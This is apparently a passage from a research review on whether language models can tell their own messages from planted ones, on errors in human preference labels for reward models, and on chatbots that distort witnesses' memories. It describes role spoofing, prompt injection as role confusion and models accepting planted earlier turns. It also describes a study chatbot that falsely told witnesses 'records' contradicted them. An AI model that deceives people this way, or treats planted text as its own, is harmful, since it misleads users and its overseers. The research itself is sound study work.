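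In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. Most of this reversal comes from a general bias towards answering "supplied", the answer they gave for 62% of their own words. People show the same bias on this kind of test.

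Psychologists separate such a leaning from a real ability to tell two sources apart with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of own words claimed) − z(share of supplied words claimed)

Here, z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A model that cannot tell the sources apart scores zero, whichever answer it gives more often. A model that identifies 38% of its own words and 24% of the supplied words as its own scores about 0.4. Most of the models scored close to zero, while people usually do well above chance. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring about 2.0 after the shorter list and 1.6 after the longer one. A score of 2.0 corresponds to about 84% correct answers for a model with no bias toward either answer.

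The delay between the pairs and the questions in Ranjan and colleagues' test consists of text rather than time. A person may forget a word during a delay, but the model still has the earlier pairs in the same conversation, with other pairs in between, and could check whether the user's message contained the second word. It has to check there because the second word appears in the assistant's turn either way, as the model's own word or as its copy of the user's. A wrong answer therefore usually means that the model failed to find or use a record it still had. However, the researchers left the maximum text length at the software's default, so the longer conversations may have lost their beginning, leaving the model no record to check.

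After the delay, the models' confidence did not predict their accuracy, as with some eyewitnesses. Telling the models whether each answer was right did not reliably help. With the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B became slightly better at telling the sources apart but also became more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Gemma 3 12B began to swap the sources in its answers.

### The same text under different labels

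The role label is the main evidence of who wrote what in an ordinary transcript, unlike in the word-pair test. Li and colleagues isolated the label's effect by presenting each of 150 short descriptions as an assistant message, a user message and a system message. The versions differed only in the label and any formatting a model's template adds to it.

A model represents text at each of its layers as long lists of numbers, so researchers can measure how far apart two versions of the same text are. To see whether the assistant version stands apart, Li and colleagues calculated

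R = (distance between the user and system versions) / (average distance from the assistant version to those two)

A low R means the model treats the two outside roles alike and its own role differently. In the model Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start out about equally far apart, with an R of 0.98. After the first layer, R for the text of the message is 0.26, so the assistant version of the message is about four times as far from the other two as they are from each other.

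Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They counted a layer as carrying a source mark if the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three in at least 80% of the texts set aside for testing. They counted a model as having the mark if at least one layer after the first third carried it, and 13 of 25 models met this standard.

They also asked each model who had written the message. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it claimed to have written the assistant version at least ten percentage points more often than either of the other versions. Seven models met this threshold, and all of them had the source mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the 13 models with the mark would be about 0.004. This calculation assumes the models are independent, although two of the seven belong to the Qwen3.8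 family and another two to OpenAI's gpt-oss family.

Ten points is also a low threshold. The table shows how often each of the seven models claimed messages when it could reason before answering, though MiMo wrote no reasoning even in this mode.

| Model | Claimed under the assistant label | Most claimed under another label |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
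| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

The researchers, not the models, wrote all of the texts, as neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you" in them, such as an account of the entries on a ledger page. The source mark therefore follows the label, whoever wrote the words, so it cannot protect a model against a rewritten transcript. If anything, a model that relies on the mark will treat whatever someone places under its label as its own. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 91% of the earlier turns that Wang and colleagues planted, as one would expect from a model that goes mostly by the label, although nobody has published the same internal measurements for Claude. A source mark should be more useful for keeping a model from confusing what the user said with what it said itself.

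### Editing the mark

To test whether models use the mark when they answer, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's and changed nothing else. All six models almost stopped claiming the message, doing so at most 7% of the time.

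The reverse edit, which gave a user message the assistant's values, made the models claim the user's text as their own, to varying degrees. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B went from claiming 4% of user messages to about half, while GLM-5.3-Flash hardly changed. Edits along random directions had much smaller effects. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged their ability to read or calculate.

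The mark also affects behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. Li and colleagues had models play a guessing game in which one player, the setter, picks a secret number. A message announced that its writer was the setter. If that message carried the assistant label, the model should wait for the user to guess, and if it carried the user label, the model should guess. Under one version of the instructions, in games where gpt-oss-20b should have acted as the setter, removing the mark reduced how often it did so by 53 percentage points. Adding the mark to the user's message raised the share of games in which the model acted as the setter by 56 points. Several edits in other models had no effect on the game, but none changed a model's behaviour in the direction opposite to the one expected.

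This means that a model's confusion about who wrote what can change what it does next, even if an investigator never asks about it. The format of the conversation history can also change whether a model recognizes its own messages. The standard template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left the block out and the model answered without reasoning, the probability that it said it wrote its own messages fell from 79% to 10%. When it could reason first, it still claimed 63%. Two applications that format history differently could therefore get opposite answers from the same model about the same message.

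More capable models don't necessarily have the mark. Li and colleagues found no relation between a model's level on these tests and its published score on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B do not. All three share the same architecture, so the difference must come from training. Li and colleagues suggest that practice as an agent may produce the mark, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from everything else it reads.

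### Recognising one's own wording

Labels are not the only evidence in a transcript, since a model's writing may also differ from other people's and other models'. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models respond to their own wording. They measured entropy, which is the surprisal that a model expects on average from the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. The entropy is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 1, and 0.69 when it gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each.

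Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Each model's average entropy was lower on its own answers than on those of any other model. Because this held for all five, the result can't be due to one model writing more predictable prose.

Both the wording of the answers and the label on them affected the model's certainty. Llama 3.1 70B was more certain when it read its own answers, even in the user's turn or without labels, and more certain still when they appeared in the assistant's turn. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such advantage for the same text. Among chat models, the effect was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

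In Llama, part of the effect that G. and Lindsey describe as implicit recognition may come from the text being easy for the model to predict, which requires no judgement about who wrote it. A model's own answer consists mostly of words to which it assigned high probability, and unsurprising words make a model's predictions of the following words more certain. When the researchers pushed Llama's internal activity towards the pattern for surprising input, the entropy of its predictions rose.

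The wording of a text can also outweigh its role label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that when a text sounded like one role but was labeled as another, the model's internal representation of it mostly matched the role it sounded like. This study included gpt-oss-20b, which followed the label closely in Li and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues used descriptions that did not sound like any particular role, so the wording did not conflict with the label. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models use both wording and labels, in proportions that vary by model.

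### "Haggis is"

A model might also check whether a text matches what it was going to write. G. and Lindsey tested this in Llama 3.1 70B with pairs of requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". After either request, they could start the model's answer with "Haggis is".

This opening is natural after the request for haggis but not after the open request, where the model usually has a different default topic. In 50 attempts at each open request, the chat-trained Llama mostly chose from a few topics, whereas the version without chat training varied its choices more. The chat-trained model was also less certain about the rest of its answer when the planted opening took it away from its usual topic than when the same opening followed the request for haggis.

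The researchers then told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked for its verdict after it had finished. They focused on five topics where it reliably noticed short planted openings. On these topics, it gave a probability between 56% and 99% to the verdict that the opening was planted.

To find out what the verdict depended on, they edited the model's key-value cache. This is the set of intermediate results that a model stores for each token it has read and consults when it processes later ones. In the haggis example, the test goes like this:

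1. The model reads the open request to think of a food.
2. The researchers start its answer with "Haggis is", and the model writes the rest.
3. They replace the cached results for the open request with those for "Describe haggis", and leave the answer untouched.
4. The model, which would otherwise have reported a planted opening, now reports that it wrote the opening itself.

The probability of the verdict "planted" fell below 1% for four of the five topics and to 16% for the fifth. The edit also worked in reverse. When the model had freely chosen a food, it correctly answered that nobody had planted the opening. After the researchers swapped in the cached results for the haggis request, it wrongly answered that the opening was planted, because the food it had written about did not match that request. This happened for all eight topics tested, although the timing of the swap mattered for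 some.

Swapping the cache after the model had finished its answer changed the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when asked. The comparison also does not use the surprise signals that affect the model's certainty. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the edit that overlapped with those signals, the verdict stayed the same, while the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore be more certain when it continues its own text without using that difference to judge whether it wrote the text.

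G. and Lindsey interpret the cached results as a stored intention, which the model compares with the content of its answer. But the swap also changes the model's record of the request, so the model may treat haggis as what the user asked for. An answer about haggis would then look normal whatever the model had planned. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on comparing the request with the answer, but it is less clear that the model retrieves a plan.

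Either way, this evidence survives tampering with the answer, because the activity at the request depends only on the text up to that point. A model that rereads the conversation will compute it again, whereas a witness whose statement has changed cannot regenerate the original memory in this way. But if the planted opening is about the food the model would have chosen anyway, there is no mismatch to find.

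The model doesn't mention such a comparison when it explains its verdicts. In one printed example, about a colour, it correctly reported that the opening had been planted and said that the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone." Its instructions had suggested looking for changes in style. An investigator who believed this explanation might conclude that the model recognises its own voice, when its verdict may have depended on the topic.

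### Planting an intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted an idea in the model's activity without replacing the request, which avoids much of the ambiguity in the haggis test. Lindsey showed Claude models an unrelated sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, as Nguyen and colleagues also did. The models typically called it an accident.

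Lindsey then repeated the exchange with concept injection, which means adding the activity pattern for an idea while a model is reading. Lindsey obtained the pattern for bread by recording the model's activity when someone asked it to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activity for other words. Lindsey added this pattern while the model read the sentence, before the planted word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted "bread" as intended and invented a reason why the word had come to mind, though in this example it then backed away from that explanation.

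Across 50 combinations of sentence and word, Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the planted word an accident when a matching idea was injected before it. Injecting an unrelated idea, or injecting the matching idea after the word, did not have a similar effect, so the interference did not just make the model more agreeable. The model seems to have used its activity from before the word as evidence of whether it had meant to say it. People make a comparable mistake when they take something they imagined for a memory.

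The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other models. Lindsey warns that such abilities are highly unreliable and that concept injection puts a model in a state it would not normally be in. In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that ideas might be injected and asked them to report any they detected. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected idea about 20% of the time, and it reported no injected ideas in 100 trials without an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the core finding in open-weight models.

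Researchers still disagree about what a model detects when it reports an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but asks whether they represent their own internal states or only react to something irregular and report it. This matters to an investigator because a model that reacts to any irregularity may report a problem without being able to tell whether the cause came from outside.

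### Linked memories

In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested this distinction by connecting two copies of the same model. Each copy read a card about choosing a delivery service. One card might tell its reader to choose the fastest service and the other to choose the most reliable. Xu then let the second copy read the first copy's key-value cache along with its own, without passing any text between the copies.

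The second copy received information from the first card but often confused whose it was. Only the first card mentioned a surcharge for Thursday deliveries, and the second copy gave the right amount every time. But when Xu asked which priority its own card had given it, it named the other copy's priority in about half of its answers. It never did so without the link. This happened in both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each card named the participant it belonged to, yet the error rate was what one would expect from a model that ignored ownership altogether.

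The confusion depended partly on the foreign cache's position. At first it occupied the same positions as the second copy's own text. When Xu moved it in front of that text, the error rate dropped to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. However, both models also became less accurate when Xu asked about the other copy's priority, so the drop did not mean that they could tell which priority belonged to which copy. When the first copy instead sent a short text message signed with its name, the second copy never mistook the priority in the message for its own.

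Xu also asked the second copy whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, after explaining that this happened in some runs. Qwen said yes in 1.1% of its answers when there was no link and 96.1% when the foreign cache was given double weight. But it also said yes in 93.9% when Xu linked it to a copy of its own memory, which contained nothing foreign, so the 96.1% figure doesn't show that it could detect a foreign memory. Llama said yes less often, but it was barely better than chance at telling a foreign memory from a copy of its own.

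These were small models with an experimental link, and larger ones might do better. But some systems already let models share caches. An assistant that reads a cache from another user's agent could adopt that user's priorities and report them as its own user's. Xu recommends that developers keep a record outside the model of where each shared cache came from.

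## Experiments with people who rate AI answers

People often fail to notice when they are handed a photograph or jam they didn't choose. If the raters who supply preference labels are equally likely to miss a swapped answer presented as their own choice, false labels could stay in the training data unnoticed. Wu's March 2026 paper tested human raters as well as model judges, and measured how wrong labels affect a reward model.

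### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person read 20 pairs of short chatbot answers side by side and picked the better answer in each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference labels that Anthropic published in 2022. In ten of the trials, the rater then saw a second page with a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to write a reason for the choice. In four of those ten trials, it was the answer the rater had rejected. The page left out the other answer and the letters A and B, so raters had to rely on memory.

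Raters detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. A detection counted only if the rater's written reason stated that this was not the answer they had selected, so merely criticising the answer counted as a miss. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign of noticing in their experiment with photographs, so their 13% and Wu's 9% are not directly comparable. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share missed, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent. Each rater saw four swaps, and someone who notices one will probably watch for the next, so the real uncertainty is larger.

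Wu also had language models sort the written reasons by which answer they described.

| What the written reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| Something in the answer the rater had really picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Something in the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific, as in "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One rater praised an answer for going into detail about what Columbus wanted to do, but only the answer the rater had originally chosen did this. The rater evidently remembered the real choice and may have hardly looked at the page. Such cases were more common than cases where a rater clearly drew on the content of the false answer. The shares are approximate because the vague reasons could belong to either group and a second review reclassified 13 of the reasons.

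By a looser standard, 40% of the participants (20 people) showed some sign of awareness. There were only 18 explicit detections, so at least two of these people must have shown it in some other way. Wu also gave everyone a questionnaire after the task. Asking afterwards can prompt suspicions that a person did not have at the time, but some raters may have noticed a swap and let it pass, as many of Grassi and colleagues' participants did. Paid raters may also avoid telling a client that the software is wrong because they need to protect their approval rate on the site, which had to be at least 95% for Wu to accept them.

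### From a missed swap to a wrong label

Wu's raters made their choices before the swap, so if those choices had been real training data, the database would have held each original choice whether or not the rater noticed the swap. Ordinary preference collection also ends with the choice and does not ask for a reason. The 91% of swaps that raters missed therefore does not estimate the share of training labels that are wrong.

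It is better evidence of how well raters would catch errors if someone asked them to check the record. Suppose a bug stores the wrong choice for 2% of pairs, and the developer shows raters their recorded choices and asks them to confirm or justify each one. If they miss 91% of the errors, about 1.8% of the labels will still be wrong after the check. For 16% of the labels to still be wrong, about 18% would have to be wrong beforehand, and Wu did not measure how often recorded choices are wrong.

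The miss rate could also be quite different in professional work. Many platforms keep both answers on the screen, so raters can compare them again. Having to write a reason might make raters look more closely, or it might push them to produce one whether or not they recognise the answer. Wu didn't ask the raters to choose a second time, so the experiment can't show whether the swaps changed their preferences, as swaps did in experiments with photographs.

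Recorded scores sometimes contradict the rater's own reasons. In 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, was browsing UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored and criticised in writing. It found very negative critiques attached to some answers with the top score of 10. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, and the same scores were in the training data for a chat model called Zephyr. The rater was a model, but the case shows that written reasons are useful, because without them the wrong 10s would have looked the same as the correct ones.

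### What random flips do to a reward model

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two answers' scores, called the margin d, into the probability p that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. Solving it for the margin gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

During training, the model pays a penalty for each label equal to −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Suppose raters pick A a fraction p of the time and the model predicts A with probability q. The average penalty is then

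−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = p, so with enough data the model learns the margin that reproduces how often A wins in the labels.

Now suppose that something flips a random fraction s of the labels. A label can favour A because the rater chose A and the label survived, or because the rater chose B and the label flipped. The new probability of a label for A is

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = s + (1 − 2s)p

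For a pair in which 90% of raters prefer A, this gives:

| Flip rate s | Share of labels for A | Margin the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The margin shrinks quickly, but A stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

As long as s is below one half, the factor 1 − 2s is positive, so the majority preference keeps its direction but becomes harder to detect. At s = 0.3, a close pair needs about six times as many labels to show which answer people prefer, because the required number grows with 1/(1 − 2s)².

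All of this assumes that every label has the same chance of flipping. A bug that always recorded the longer answer as the winner would reverse the order of every pair in which people prefer the shorter one, even if it affected far fewer than half of all labels.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu flipped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and used the altered data to train two small reward models, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the average margin fell by half at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

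The formula gives a halfway point of about 19% for a pair with p = 0.9, and at most 25% for any pair. Gemma's figure lies outside that range, so the formula is only a rough guide to a real model, which is trained on each pair once and has to generalise from similar ones. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more wrong labels, but a comparison of two models that also differ in design and training settings is not enough to establish that.

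Accuracy changed much less, as the formula predicts. Compared with training on the original labels, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The fall was large only at 50%, where it reached 17.4 points. A developer who watched only accuracy might dismiss the 4.5-point fall as an unlucky training run, although the DeBERTa model had lost more than half of its margin by then.

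Wu writes in the abstract that standard evaluation metrics cannot detect this damage. When Wu compared a corrupted model with a clean one pair by pair, a more sensitive statistical test found a difference in 64% of comparisons at a flip rate of 10% and in all of them at 20% and above. But a developer who doesn't know that the labels are wrong has no clean model to use in this test.

The corrupted models' scores also depended more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped, so longer answers gained an advantage that the raters had not given them.

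Wu also chose which pairs to flip by margin instead of at random. Flipping the 30% with the smallest margins did more damage than flipping the 30% with the largest. Real mistakes are probably more common among close pairs, since people seem to miss more swaps when they had little preference between the answers at first. A test with random flips may therefore underestimate the harm from the same number of human errors.

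In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu judged the chosen answers by a separate reference score. Selection improved that score by 0.335 when the reward model was trained on the original labels, but did no better than picking at random when half the labels were flipped.

Failure at 50% was inevitable because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about what raters prefer. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew, which is more worrying. The highest of 100 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of ten, so rising scores don't show that the answers are improving. Wu did not fully train a chatbot against the corrupted reward models, which could reduce or increase the damage.

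### Preferences that change without a swap

Labels that nobody has tampered with can also be unreliable, because raters do not always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

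Raters would make the same choice on both occasions 68% of the time if each favoured one answer in a pair and picked it with 80% probability, independently each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Some of the other 32% may not have been reversals, since raters could also answer "about the same". The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but with only ten people it could be due to chance.

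Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such changes in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of ratings on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases in which one person gave an identical question and answer scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers that people give without having an opinion. The raters may instead have been inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, but a person can pass such a check and still not care how good a greeting is.

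They also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. If these raters were making errors, the errors did not cancel out as random flips would. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

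The wording of the instructions also affects ratings. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave ten experienced freelancers differently worded versions of the same rating instructions. The freelancers' agreement averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the raters, but two earlier studies that the paper cites found that rewording alone lowered kappa by about 0.1. Model judges were much more sensitive to wording than the freelancers were.

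Experiments with random assignment give the clearest evidence that a display can change what raters report. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One group saw how many points each path had collected, another saw how far each path fell short of the best possible play, and a third saw neither figure.

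Participants' choices moved towards whichever number was on the screen, although nobody had told them to use these numbers. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question. This also shifted preferences, but only some versions did so reliably. All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, so the display probably changed how they applied the rules rather than what they thought the goal was. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a way to get more useful labels, but a badly designed display could just as easily make labels worse.

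Paths in a game are very different from chatbot answers, and there is less evidence about how people judge chatbot answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle changes to an interface affect its users. The French government runs a public site where users vote on answers from two models. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the site's data, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that formatting was associated with winning votes there, but the votes alone cannot show whether the formatting swayed people unfairly or made the answers better.

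Averaging unreliable labels can still give a reliable result. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers that had advertisements in different places. It repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect, which is good evidence that random errors were averaging out. This method cannot detect errors that most raters share, such as a liking for tidy formatting, because they appear in both halves.

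### Labelling errors found years later

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) at Google audited HH-RLHF, a dataset that had been public for four years. They flagged 8,500 pairs in the training set whose labels conflicted with those on similar conversations, then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, check them. Gemini judged 3,873 records faulty, including some in which the rater had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

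In the test set, which Wu also used, Gemini confirmed 191 errors among the flagged pairs. Song and colleagues then asked two other models to judge them. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on 38. The number of confirmed errors therefore varies fivefold depending on how much agreement is required. Language models may also share tastes that human raters don't, so even the errors all three agreed on could be differences of opinion rather than mistakes.

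The total number of wrong labels in HH-RLHF is harder to estimate. Gemini flagged 14.9% of a random sample of training records as faulty, though it judged each one next to the similar record that contradicted it most. Wu estimates that the data already contained 10–15% noise, citing Anthropic's finding that its researchers agreed with its raters on only about 63% of pairs. That agreement rate could mean more noise than Wu assumes. If researchers and raters made independent errors equally often, each group would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the disagreement must also come from real differences in taste, which an audit should not correct.

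Repairing the data had a small effect on the usual measure, the share of test pairs that the model ranks in line with the human label. Song and colleagues trained a model once on the original pairs and once after reversing 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs in which both answers were faulty. The share rose from 68.45% to 68.96%. A small gain is unsurprising, because the repairs changed only about 2.4% of the training pairs, and Wu's reward models had lost less than a point of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped.

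*RLTHF* (2025) describes a much more drastic repair, in which the researchers reversed every HH-RLHF label that conflicted with a reward model's scores, a quarter of the total. The chatbot they trained on the altered dataset improved more than one trained on the original. The reversals therefore seem to have corrected more errors than they introduced, but the result doesn't show that a quarter of the labels were wrong. Neither this experiment nor Song and colleagues' audit can show how the errors arose, because a misclick, a careless reading and a preference the rater would have reversed three days later all leave the same record.

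## Experiments and field reports on people who rely on AI-written accounts

People who rate pairs of chatbot answers can reread both if the platform keeps them on the screen. But someone who uses AI to record a crime or a meeting usually can't replay the event, so they have to check the AI's account against their own memory, which the account may already have changed.

### A police chatbot that confirmed mistakes

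Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot can add false details to a witness's memory. Elizabeth Loftus, who ran the car accident experiments of the 1970s, was among the researchers. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop, then had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes.

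A control group of 50 answered no questions before the memory test. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Fifty of them answered in an online survey, 50 typed their answers to a chatbot with a fixed script, and 50 typed theirs to a GPT-4-based chatbot that also commented on their answers.

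In the memory test, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Chan and colleagues counted each answer on the "yes" side about one of the five false details as a false memory. All but six people took the test again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five details that each group accepted.

| Questioning before the test | Same day | A week later |
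|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The GPT-4 group accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group on the first day, but only 1.8 times as many a week later. The gap narrowed because the control group's rate nearly doubled. The first memory test may have caused some of that rise, since its questions mentioned things like a robber's tattoo, which the control group had not come across before.

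Results for the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ reliably, so there is little sign that chatting by itself did much harm. The GPT-4 chatbot differed from the scripted one in its feedback, because Chan and colleagues had instructed it to praise answers that accepted a false detail and to tell people who disputed the supposed facts that the evidence contradicted them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have." No such records existed, but the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

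Chan and colleagues connect this result to sycophancy, but an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo. Their chatbot posed as an AI police interviewer and pushed a falsehood the researchers had chosen. The experiment therefore measures how much harm misleading feedback can do, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would give it. A fixed script with the same praise might have worked as well, since one congratulatory sentence was enough to make witnesses in the 1998 lineup experiment remember a better view of the gunman.

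Some participants may also have said "yes" because they trusted the police chatbot's records over their own memory. In Lindsay and Johnson's experiment with pictures, many misled people could still distinguish what they had seen from what they had read when asked to. Chan and colleagues did not ask their participants to make this distinction.

Their confidence measure mixes how sure people were with how often they had false memories. They report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group. Each false memory scores at least 1 on the confidence scale, but the control group averaged 0.475, so the average must include zeros where people had no false memory.

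People were more easily misled if they had used chatbots less, knew more about AI in general, or were more interested in crime. These patterns came from a model with 17 predictors, so some could be due to chance. Whether participants considered the AI trustworthy made no detectable difference.

### Follow-up experiments

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), again including Chan and Loftus, replaced the video with a news-style article, which 180 people read. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in both cases the AI was either honest or misleading. The articles were about Thai elections, drug development and shoplifting, and the misleading versions mixed false points with true ones (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Participants then said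 whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article.

Participants who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. This supports the earlier result using a better question, because answering "yes" means making a claim about the source. However, this group was the least confident in its memories, whereas Chan and colleagues found that their chatbot raised confidence in false memories.

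The evidence on summaries is weaker. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A conversation may create more false memories than a summary simply because it takes longer and repeats the false points.

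*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024) raises concerns about photographs that are altered after the event. In one scenario, a phone automatically removes bystanders from a picture and keeps no original, and the owner later gives false testimony based on the edited version. In the experiment, as summarized by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at images, did an unrelated task, and then saw the same images again, AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos. Videos made from edited images had the largest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false recollections as in the control group. Confidence in the false memories was 1.19 times as high.

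These three experiments share several researchers, so independent replications would be valuable. In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, Milne and May report that AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts made recall less accurate and added errors. This finding comes from their ongoing research, and they give no figures yet.

### Chatbots that only ask

A chatbot can also help a witness remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third of them gave a brief account to a person, a third gave one to a chatbot called ChatCharlie, and the rest gave none. ChatCharlie's questions followed those that police in England and Wales use for a first account. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

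The ChatCharlie group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for those who had first spoken to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. The ChatCharlie group therefore recalled almost half again as many correct details as the group with no early account, and it was no less accurate, with about 89% of its statements correct against 85%. People who recall an event soon afterwards tend to remember it better later, and ChatCharlie prompted participants to do so without telling them what had happened.

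Most people who write a statement with AI will use a general-purpose chatbot. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second video of an apparent robbery in a convenience store and had them write a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen people used GPT-4 without added instructions. For the other 15, the researchers instructed it to follow an eyewitness interviewing protocol, asking open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and no leading ones.

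An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test. This does not show that either version was harmless, because no group wrote without AI. Users of the ordinary GPT-4 viewed the intruder less favourably than the protocol group did. In the protocol group, people who felt they had a clear picture of the event also tended to remember it better, whereas in the ordinary group they tended instead to rate GPT-4's output as more accurate. The study had few participants and made several comparisons, so these differences need to be replicated.

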